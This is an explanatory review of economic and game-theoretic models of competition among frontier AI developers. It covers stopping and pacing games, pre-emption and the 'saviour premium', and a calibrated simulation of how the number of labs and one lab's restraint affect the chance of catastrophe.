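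Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Each firm could then hold back more easily, because it would quickly learn if its rival had sped up.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, published a few weeks earlier, assumes that both firms advance at full speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again because, Fudenberg and Koh reason, it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, as if disaster struck when the technology crossed an unknown threshold. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If only one stops, the danger continues and the stopped firm's profits shrink as its rival pulls ahead.

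If each firm knows that the other is rational and immediately sees when the other stops, they stop no earlier than a monopolist would and no later than a firm that always assumes its rival's technology will stay where it is. At that later point, a firm can stop safely because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped weaken this assurance. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the hazard is 1, so racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they go somewhat too far because each would like the other to stop first.

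The outcome is worse when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational, meaning that it would stop if it learned that the other firm had stopped. The three trust regions below assume that news takes two units of time to arrive on average. The "patient" column uses Fudenberg and Koh's values, and the "impatient" column applies their formulas to firms that discount the future five times as fast.

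| Trust | Patient firms | Impatient firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 9% | Below 26% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| Intermediate | 9–17% | 26–72% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| High | Above 17% | Above 72% | There is a limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever |

In the high region, that limit falls quickly as trust rises. For patient firms that trust each other at 50 percent, the limit is about 4 percent. These firms need little trust because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to them as racing. For the impatient firms, it is worth only two and a half times as much, so they need far more trust. Nobody has measured these values for AI companies, so the model can't show which region the industry is in.

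Faster news of a rival's stopping has two opposing effects. It encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if each waits for the other, neither stops. When trust is about 8 percent, patient firms can stop together if the delay in news is more than about 2.3 units of time. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Modest improvements in monitoring can therefore do harm when trust is low. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which doesn't include doubts about the rival's rationality, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder.

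In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists after every firm has stopped. They find that firms would then respond to how quickly the hazard was growing rather than how high it was. A uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard shortens the race because safety research eventually removes the danger for firms that wait.

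### What a cautious entrant could change

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have exactly two firms with the same payoffs, so any conclusion about a cautious entrant has to be inferred. The clearest inference is that an entrant behind the leader can't reduce the hazard by going slowly, because the leader alone determines it. The entrant only falls further behind. Fudenberg and Koh add that when a follower slows down, waiting becomes less attractive to the leader. If the two firms are level and one slows down alone, it becomes the follower, and the danger grows just as fast as before.

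Under the pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up. A cautious entrant can do the same without adding to the hazard, as long as it stays behind the leader. But until it draws level, it looks the same as a reckless competitor. The benefit comes from the leader's belief about what the entrant will do next. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader slows down if it thinks the follower has more than a 17 percent chance of holding back. An entrant with a convincing reputation for caution could meet that condition where an ordinary competitor might not.

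A cautious firm in the lead has more influence, but only for a limited time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Suppose the leader considers a disaster twice as bad as losing its profits. A hazard of 0.6 then affects its decisions like a hazard of 1.2, which is above the upper cutoff, so it slows down even if its rival never will. This keeps everyone safe until the rival catches up. If the rival then races past, the cautious firm loses its lead and its control over the hazard.

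A cautious entrant might also raise trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm counts as trustworthy if it is willing to stop once its rival has, even if it hasn't promised to stop alone. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said something close to this about a pause in January 2026. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of a unilateral pause therefore needn't have destroyed this kind of trust, provided rivals still believe it would join a shared pause. But the cautious lab must also trust its rival. If it thinks the rival will never stop, it does better by racing than by stopping (1.18 against 0.74 in the example), unless it gives disaster extra weight.

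### What a third firm could undo

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the most capable firm determines the hazard, so two firms can't keep the frontier at the safety threshold if a third races past them. Pacing also makes it easier for a third firm to catch up. While the leaders move at speed g, the rate at which safety rises, any follower can move at full speed and close a gap G in G/(1 − g) units of time. If g is half of full speed, a firm one unit behind catches up in two units of time. The longer the leaders hold back, the more firms reach the frontier and have to be part of the arrangement.

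An extra firm also makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose two impatient incumbents each think the other is 75 percent likely to stop if they do, just above the 72 percent boundary of the high-trust region. If a third firm joins and they consider it 50 percent likely to stop, the chance that both rivals would stop falls to about 38 percent, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium again. Even if the entrant is a cautious lab that they consider 95 percent likely to stop, the chance is 71 percent, still just below the boundary. This calculation is rough because a third firm would also change the payoffs. But adding even a fully trustworthy firm can't raise the chance that everyone stops unless it also makes the incumbents more trustworthy, for example by persuading them to open their labs to outside evaluators. A cautious lab does more for trust if it replaces a firm that nobody trusts than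 if it joins as an extra competitor.

Adding firms wouldn't by itself prevent restraint if all firms could fully observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far firms go holds for any number of firms, as long as each sees every stop immediately and all know that the others are rational. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it and stop in turn, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop. Extra firms undermine restraint when news of a stop travels slowly or firms doubt that their rivals are rational. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable, though they infer this from the 2013 model rather than their own.

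If every firm near the frontier added to the danger, instead of only the leader, a cautious lab that stopped would lower the hazard directly, even from second place. But Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that its exit could encourage the remaining firms to race for longer, because racing would be safer for them.

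## Pre-emption models and the developer that trusts itself more than its rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that stops cooperating gains a lead but not a final victory. In pre-emption models, the first deployment ends the race, so rivals can't punish a firm that pre-empts them by deploying early.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

Tan sets out a model of this kind in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, released in December 2025 and since revised. Two players, such as the United States and China, each hold an option to deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability p, the AGI turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and the player that deployed it gains V. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D. In the winner-takes-all case, the two players expect:

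leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D

Time spent on safety research raises p, quickly at first and then more slowly. Both players would therefore like to wait if neither feared the other.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which role a player prefers. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/p, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each player wants to deploy first even though it expects to lose by deploying.

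Suppose I is 8, D is 100 and p is 0.8. The suicide region then runs from V = 10 to V = 35. At V = 20, the leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower's is −20, so both try to lead. Doubling D to 200 raises the region's upper limit to V = 60 and leaves the lower limit at 10. Tan concludes that greater danger doesn't slow the race and only widens the range of V over which racing is irrational for the players jointly.

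Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* draws the same contrast for a general audience and places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region already. But the contrast depends on what each player expects of the other. Tan's nuclear power holds back because it expects its rival to do the same, whereas the rival of Tan's AI developer deploys at once if the developer holds back. If neither side deployed AGI, each would get 0, which is better than −12. Assuming that each has an even chance of being first if both try, a player at V = 20 should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do so. With D at 200, that threshold rises to 89 percent. So at a single moment, a worse disaster does favour restraint, as in the previous section's coordination games.

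Tan's conclusion is stronger if AGI keeps getting safer and more valuable. At some point deploying will be worthwhile in its own right, and each player knows that the other will then deploy. Each therefore wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes the date earlier until deploying first is no better than following.

An example with dates shows how much this raises the risk. Suppose p is 39 percent after one year of safety research, 63 percent after two years and 80 percent after 3.2 years, and V doubles every year, reaching 10 at 3.2 years. I and D are still 8 and 100. A lone developer would not deploy before about 4.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 11 percent. Two developers that fear each other deploy at 3.2 years, when the risk is 20 percent. The dates here and below are new calculations from Tan's payoffs, because Tan derives the thresholds but not the timing.

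### The saviour premium

Suppose now that a player puts the chance that its own AGI is aligned at p, and the chance that its rival's is aligned at only q. Its gain from leading instead of following becomes

pV − I + D(p − q).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. D matters again, but a worse disaster now makes the player more eager to lead. With p at 80 percent and q at 75 percent, the premium is 5, and the value at which the player wants to lead falls from 10 to 3.75. If the player thinks its rival's AGI is more than eight percentage points less safe than its own, it would want to lead even if AGI were worth nothing. With D at 200, that threshold falls to four points. In this Saviour's Trap, the developers that worry most about disaster and trust their rivals' precautions least have the strongest reason to race.

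Tan finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's case for being at the frontier and in the public positions of Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman, who has presented OpenAI's approach as a hedge against authoritarian AI. Several developers can believe they are the safest, even though at most one of them is.

The table extends the dated example to developers A and B. A "safer" AGI is five points more likely to be aligned than the other developer's would be on the same date. Each developer knows how safe its own AGI is and can see when the other is about to deploy.

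| Beliefs and facts | First deployment | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the AGIs equally safe, and they are | 3.2 years | 20% |
| Only A thinks its own is safer, and A is wrong | 3.2 years | 20% |
| Each thinks its own is safer, and both are wrong | 2.1 years | 35% |
| A's is safer, but B thinks they are equal | 3.3 years | 19% |
| A's is safer, and both know it | 3.9 years | 14% |
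| A's is safer, but B thinks B's is | 2.2 years | 34% |

If only developer A trusts itself more than its rival, that does no harm here, even if A is wrong. A would be willing to deploy at 2.1 years, but it gains by waiting until B is about to deploy. This depends on A being able to see how close B is. If it can't, A may deploy at any time from 2.1 years on.

When both developers hold the belief, each is afraid to wait for the other. They deploy more than a year earlier, and the risk rises from 20 to 35 percent. The risk is almost as high when one of them is right. In the last row, A is the safer developer and wins the race, but the risk is still 34 percent because B's mistaken confidence forced A to deploy so early. The outcome is best when both agree about who is safer. B then has less reason to go first, since A's AGI is less likely to kill it, and A can use the extra time.

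The saviour premium is real, because if somebody is certain to deploy today, it is better that the safer developer does. But a developer can go wrong by comparing its own AGI today with its rival's today, because the rival might not deploy until later. At 2.1 years, A's AGI carries a 35 percent risk, and B's would be just as safe less than four months afterwards. If B thinks the two are equal, it won't deploy before 3.3 years, when its AGI carries a 24 percent risk. A would therefore make disaster more likely by deploying at 2.1 years to protect the world from B. To justify going first, a safety-minded lab has to show that its safety advantage outweighs the safety work either side could have done in the meantime.

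Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, would slow the race. If it only raises the players' estimate of D, it changes nothing when each trusts its rival's AGI as much as its own, and it speeds them up when each trusts its own more. A warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. Tan suggests making the leader deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In the first example, a 42 percent share would keep both players from deploying until V reached 60, the value that covers their combined expected losses. A deposit of 200, twice D, would do the same, but Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the damage from a global catastrophe.

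Sharing the prize does not remove the saviour premium, though. Even if the players split the prize equally, one that thinks its own AGI is ten points safer has a premium of 10, which is more than the deployment cost of 8. An outside evaluator that both players trusted could do more, because if it convinced B that A's AGI was safer, the players would move from the last row of the table to the row above.

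### Learning from a rival's accident

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a contest that need not end when one firm deploys. Each of two firms can deploy an AI in the first period, in the second or not at all. A safe AI earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one causes an accident that costs the firm L. If both firms are in the market, they split profits and losses equally.

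A firm that deploys early learns for certain whether its AI is safe, and withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits can run private tests, which never flag a safe AI as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. The two firms' AIs may share flaws because many systems build on a few similar models, so an accident at one firm is evidence about the other's product. If both AIs are safe, a firm that deployed first keeps more than half of the market.

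Choi and colleagues concentrate on AIs so risky that early deployment loses money in the first period. If the tests are perfect, a firm also learns nothing by deploying early, so the two firms would earn most if both waited. Whether they wait depends on the early loss and the head start. The early loss is what a firm expects to lose in the first period by deploying alone. The head start is the extra market share the firm gains by being first, multiplied by the chance that both AIs are safe (with both periods counting equally).

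- If the head start is worth more than the early loss, each firm deploys early whatever the other does. This is a race to the bottom.
- If it is worth between half the early loss and all of it, each firm deploys early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- If it is worth less than half the early loss, both firms wait.

The half comes from sharing. A firm that joins its rival in deploying early bears only half of the first-period loss.

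Suppose each AI has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, an accident costs 1 and the first firm keeps 70 percent of the market. The early loss is then 0.10. If the two AIs' flaws are unrelated, the head start is worth 0.04, and both firms wait. If the flaws are perfectly correlated, the head start is worth 0.09, and fear of missing out can start a race. Correlation raises the head start's value because a head start only matters if the rival survives, and similar AIs are more likely to be safe together.

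Imperfect tests make the opposite failure possible. The next table shows each firm's expected profit, calculated from the paper's formulas with the same accident cost and market share as before and with perfectly correlated flaws.

| Chance that the AIs are unsafe | Share of unsafe AIs that tests catch | Both deploy early | Both wait | Deploying early alone | Waiting while the rival deploys | Outcome |
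|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 95% | 0.190 | 0.204 | 0.242 | 0.138 | Race to the bottom |
| 57% | 95% | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.161 | 0.129 | Both deploy or both wait |
| 62% | 75% | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.114 | Both wait |

In the top row, deploying early is better for each firm whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both waited. In the middle row, a firm should deploy early only if it thinks its rival is more than about 62 percent likely to do so. In the bottom row, the tests are poor and a real deployment would be informative, so the firms would earn more in total if at least one of them deployed early. Neither does, because a firm that deploys early earns 0.026, while its rival can wait, learn from any accident, and earn 0.114.

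This free-riding is a failure only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when nobody deploys early. In the bottom row, the chance of an accident is 62 percent if either firm deploys early and 27 percent if both wait. Learning from an accident also helps only if the accident is survivable and the product can be withdrawn, so this benefit does not extend to the disasters that Tan has in mind.

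The models also differ in how danger affects a race. In Tan's model, the prospect of a more harmful disaster never delays deployment. In Choi and colleagues' model, a higher chance of an accident moves the firms from racing to free-riding, and then to a point where neither would gain from early deployment, separately or together. As with Tsoy's model, the difference lies in who bears the harm. Each of Choi and colleagues' firms bears only the harm from its own accidents, so it can avoid that harm by waiting and has no safety reason to pre-empt a careless rival.

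Liability is therefore a natural remedy, but it shouldn't always equal the full damage, because a firm doesn't collect the full benefit of its product either. If customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay a quarter of the damage. Setting liability this way aligns the two firms' joint interest with society's, but doesn't stop them from racing each other. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the head start, for instance by supporting openly available models, and encouraging more varied approaches to AI. Where these measures aren't enough, they see a case for regulating deployment directly.

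They treat the two firms as identical but acknowledge that real firms differ. They mention Anthropic's reputation for caution, but also the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, one of its safety researchers, who wrote in February 2026 of constant pressure within the organization "to set aside what matters most". One person's letter can't show how often the company gave in to that pressure.

Their formulas can still suggest what a cautious firm would do. Suppose one of the two firms counts an accident as costing 2 instead of 1. It then waits in all three rows of the table. In the top row, the other firm deploys early by itself and takes the whole market, so the chance of an accident is still 54 percent. In the middle row, the other firm would deploy early only out of fear of being left behind, so it waits too. If both would otherwise have deployed early, the chance of an accident falls from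 57 percent to about 6. In the bottom row, both firms were waiting anyway, so the chance of an accident doesn't change.

### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can each deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology ranges from level 1 to level 3 and may rise by one level per period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe.

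A disaster gives both states −1, winning gives 0 and losing gives −e, where e is again enmity. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, but deploying its best version now would win the race 30 percent of the time, cause a disaster 10 percent of the time and otherwise leave it to lose. Deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, which is better than −e if enmity is above 0.25. If the laggard's technology is so poor that it would win only 5 percent of the time, with the same risk of disaster, enmity has to be above 0.67. The laggard is therefore most dangerous when its enmity is high and it is just capable enough to have a chance of winning.

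Such a laggard may become safer by catching up. With more knowledge, it can deploy equally powerful technology at less risk, and it has a better chance of reaching the safe version first.

The leader sometimes takes more risk than it otherwise would, because a successful deployment ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. This resembles the saviour premium, except that the leader's low opinion of its rival is correct by assumption. The laggard knows less, so the same capability is more dangerous when the laggard deploys it.

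Better safety research can also backfire. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid deploying their most capable versions if doing so carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy them at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while a much larger improvement would make it less likely. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, since they may already be using their most dangerous versions.

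### A third competitor

Adding a third player can reverse the results of a two-player pre-emption model. The clearest cases come from research on when firms enter a new market as the cost of entry falls. With two firms, the more profitable one always enters first. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) shows that with three firms, a less profitable one may enter first. If the strong firm enters first, the two weak firms may race each other to be second, which soon ends its monopoly. If a weak firm enters first, the strong firm can wait, because the remaining weak firm is little threat to it. The first weak firm may therefore get a longer monopoly than the strong firm would have, which leads it to enter first.

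A third firm can also delay the first investment. Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2009), in *Investment in oligopoly under uncertainty*, find that the first investment comes later with three identical firms than with two, though earlier than with one. Being first is worth less if others will soon follow. Neither result concerns safety, and both require that later entrants still earn something. They may apply to AI products that share a market, but they can't apply to a contest that ends with the first deployment.

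Stafford, Trager and Dafoe report that their main results still hold with more than two states. In some of their numerical examples, a race with two leaders and one laggard is safer than one with a single leader or a three-way tie. But they conjecture that extra competitors raise the risk when states can easily learn each other's secrets. Two evenly matched states may each hold back in the hope of reaching the safe version first, and each has less hope of doing so as more states join. Choi and colleagues don't consider a third firm.

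Tan argues that the loss from a disaster still cancels out with any number of players, because it appears in everyone's payoff. In the dated example, adding a third developer with the same beliefs as the other two would leave the first deployment at 3.2 years. If beliefs differ, the developer most eager to deploy waits until just before the second most eager would, so the second most eager determines the date. An entrant that trusts itself more than two ordinary incumbents therefore deploys just before 3.2 years. If its AGI really is five percentage points safer than theirs, the risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But if a second developer, either a new entrant or an incumbent, becomes equally sure of itself, the first deployment moves up to about 2.1 years.

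## A calibrated simulation of more labs and of one lab's restraint

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes its numbers from a published scenario, unlike most of the worked examples so far. Gan, whose model of computing power for safety research appeared earlier, uses those numbers to simulate a change in the number of labs and one lab's decision to slow down.

### The parts of the model

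Each lab has its own frontier AI and its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It puts a constant share x of that power into capability research, puts 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Each lab chooses only x. A cautious lab is one that commits to a lower x than its rivals.

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A lab that puts half its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months. The second half of the progress takes only about three of those months, because better models speed up the research. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end by only four months, since a slower lab reaches each stage with more computing power.

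During the takeoff period, every lab's AI adds to the hazard. Part of the hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the rest comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Slowing down adds months of exposure, so it would increase the danger if safety research made no progress, but it also gives that research more time before each dangerous step.

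A disaster at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. If no disaster occurs, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. In the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of both of its rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

In this model, every lab continues to the end of its own takeoff period even after another lab has arrived first, and the hazards add up. A cautious lab can win the prize, but it can't make the world safer by winning in place of a riskier lab, which was the first of the four channels set out at the start. Safety knowledge doesn't pass between labs either, so the model is mainly useful for studying how rivals change their speed in response to a cautious lab.

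### When a lab will accept a month's delay

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.39. Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the amount by which H falls if all labs arrive one month later. When V is 8.3 percent, a month's delay lowers H by 0.083 and lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent.

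Suppose there are N equal labs, each responsible for one Nth of the hazard. If one of them delays by a month on its own, the total falls by only V/N. The lab pays for the delay in two ways:

- Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

Here κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn is π = Π/(Π + NB). The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

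V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. The total hazard falls by the full V and nobody loses ground in the contest, so the only cost is discounting. The condition becomes

V ≥ r.

In the baseline there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A racing lab that delays by a month loses 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through the contest, for a total of 2.75 percent. The lab counts only a third of the hazard, so it will wait only if V is at least three times that total, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a V of 0.25 percent is enough to justify waiting.

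V shrinks as labs slow down, so they cut their research until V falls to the threshold. Three racing labs stop cutting at a research share of 50 percent. Under the shared rule that would earn them the most, they would cut it to 0.06 percent, stretching the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months.

| Three labs | Threshold for V, per month | Research share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
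| Racing, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Choosing separately, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent. But it closes only the last 27 points, or 39 percent, if the labs already count the whole hazard from their own research. The share depends on the order because the two causes of racing multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives every gain from speed three times the weight it should have, and the prize is the largest of those gains. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

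Computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so by the end a research share of 0.06 percent is larger than all the computing power the lab started with. The safest outcomes in the table therefore assume that labs keep expanding their data centres for almost six years while barely improving their models. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of disaster is 47 percent.

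### From one lab to five

An extra lab raises the threshold for a racing lab in two ways. Each lab becomes responsible for a smaller part of the hazard, and there is one more rival to take the prize from. With Π fixed at 3B, the threshold is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of disaster. With three labs, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Four or five labs put everything except the safety share into research, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

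These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. Four labs are therefore no more dangerous than three unless they go faster, and each lab's AI becomes safer merely because another lab exists. Gan uses this assumption to isolate how competition changes the labs' choices, not to estimate the physical danger of another frontier AI.

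The alternative is to give each lab a fixed hazard of its own, equal to its third of the total in the three-lab baseline. Each lab then always counts a third of H, however many rivals it has, and the threshold becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

The contest part of this threshold peaks at three labs. With more competitors, each lab starts with a smaller chance of winning the prize, and a head start adds less to that chance. A month's lead adds about 1.7 percentage points with three labs and 1.2 with five. The right half of the table comes from solving Gan's formulas for this case.

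| Labs | Research share, industry hazard fixed | Chance of disaster | Research share, each lab's hazard fixed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

When each lab's hazard is fixed, adding a fourth and fifth lab makes everyone slow down a little, but total risk still rises because there are more frontier AIs that could fail. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab in every calibrated case from one lab to five, but doesn't prove that this holds in general. Fixing each lab's hazard seems closer to what happens when a real company enters, though it may overstate the danger if labs' methods are so similar that their AIs would tend to fail together.

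With either method, the second lab adds the most risk, as in the 2013 model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The size of the increase is new, because a lone lab in this calibration is so patient that it nearly stops, but no longer does so once it has a single rival.

### One of three labs slows down

If one of the three racing labs commits to the common-rule share of 0.06 percent and the other two respond in their own best interest, those two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

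Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own AI. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of disaster would have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response contributes only four of the 18 points. Their cut from 50 to 35 percent delays them by only about two months.

The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though everyone is more likely to survive, while each rival's more than doubles. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a mild commitment could benefit the lab enough to make up for what it gives up. In Gan's baseline, even a mild commitment brings no such benefit, because rivals don't react to it.

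Whether they react depends on two opposing effects. When one lab slows slightly, each rival's chance of the prize rises. It then has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's lead also adds more to its chance of winning than before, which is a reason to speed up. The first effect is stronger if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and the second is stronger if Π/B is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so a rival always slows down. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and the baseline value is exactly three. With four labs it has to be worth more than eight times B, and with five labs more than fifteen times. Unless the prize grows as well, a crowded industry is therefore more likely to answer a small act of restraint with extra speed.

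A voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep to the common-rule share wouldn't last in this model. At that share, another month's delay would be worth only 0.25 percent to the industry, far below the 8.3 percent a racing lab needs before it will wait, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

### Adding a cautious lab or restraining an existing one

The chance of disaster is 53 percent with two racing labs and 57 percent with two racing labs plus a third that has almost stopped. The four-point difference does not show that an extremely cautious entrant adds that much risk, because hazard is divided differently in the two cases. Each racing lab carries half of the industry's hazard and takes into account half of the danger it creates when there are two labs, but both shares fall to a third when there are three.

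Fixing each lab's hazard at the three-lab level makes the cases comparable. The first row below comes from the calculation in the previous table, and the other rows come from Gan.

| Third lab | Research share of the other two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 56% |
| Research share of 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Research share of 5% | 44% | 65% |
| Research share of 10% | 46% | 68% |
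| Ordinary racing lab | 50% | 75% |

A third lab that has almost stopped adds only about one point, mostly through the small remaining danger of its own AI. A lab that keeps 10 percent of its computing power in research adds about 12 points, compared with 19 or 20 for an ordinary competitor. But 10 percent is already a severe limit for a company that hopes to stay at the frontier.

A cautious lab's effect on risk therefore depends on what would have happened without it. It lowers the chance of disaster by up to 18 percentage points if it replaces an ordinary racing lab, but every version of it in the table raises the risk if it joins two labs that would otherwise have raced alone. The increase is partly built into the model, which adds each lab's hazard to the total and doesn't let a careful winner stop the others.

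### Making every lab spend more on safety

A lab could also be cautious by doing more safety research. Gan tests this only as a requirement on every lab, with the extra computing power diverted from serving customers. Doubling safety research's share of computing power to 10 percent lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 67.5 percent, and raising it to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent.

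In both cases the labs undo part of the benefit. Faster safety research leaves less hazard for another month's delay to remove, so V falls and the labs speed up until V is back at their threshold. At a 10 percent safety share, they raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent. At 25 percent, they raise it to 75 percent, the most they can. Had they stayed at 50 percent, the chance of disaster would have been about 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent. Labs respond the same way when safety research becomes more productive. Under the common rule, by contrast, a 25 percent safety share leaves only a 4 percent risk.

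*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that labs devote at least 25 percent of their resources to safety research and at least 70 percent to serving customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's simulation, the cap on capability research reduces risk more than the safety minimum does. Holding every lab to the 5 percent cap cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent even if safety spending doesn't change. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

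### How much the results depend on the inputs

The 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent chance of disaster and the three labs all come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gave concrete numbers "for the sake of example". The example also supposes that a regime of outside risk assessments would reduce the chance of disaster to about 40 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses that figure to set how much safety research accomplishes, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would achieve the same reduction. All the model's results about the benefit of delay depend on this assumption. Gan concedes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

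The 50 percent research share is also an input. Gan assumes that racing labs choose it, then sets κ to the value that produces that choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to choose that share if fear of disaster were the only thing restraining them. It isn't evidence that competition drives labs to put half their computing power into research.

The assumed share is at least close to what labs do now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. It also estimates that this power quadrupled in each of the previous two years, which matches the model's growth rate. According to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so about 60 percent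 went to research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research computing during one week. If research still had a 60 percent share, safety work took less than 4 percent of the total, a little below the 5 percent that Gan assumes.

But real labs serve customers because customers pay them. In Gan's model that revenue has no value to a lab, so a lab unafraid of disaster would put 95 percent of its computing power into research. If the need for revenue keeps real labs' research share near half, one can infer little from that share about how strong the contest is or how much the labs fear a disaster.

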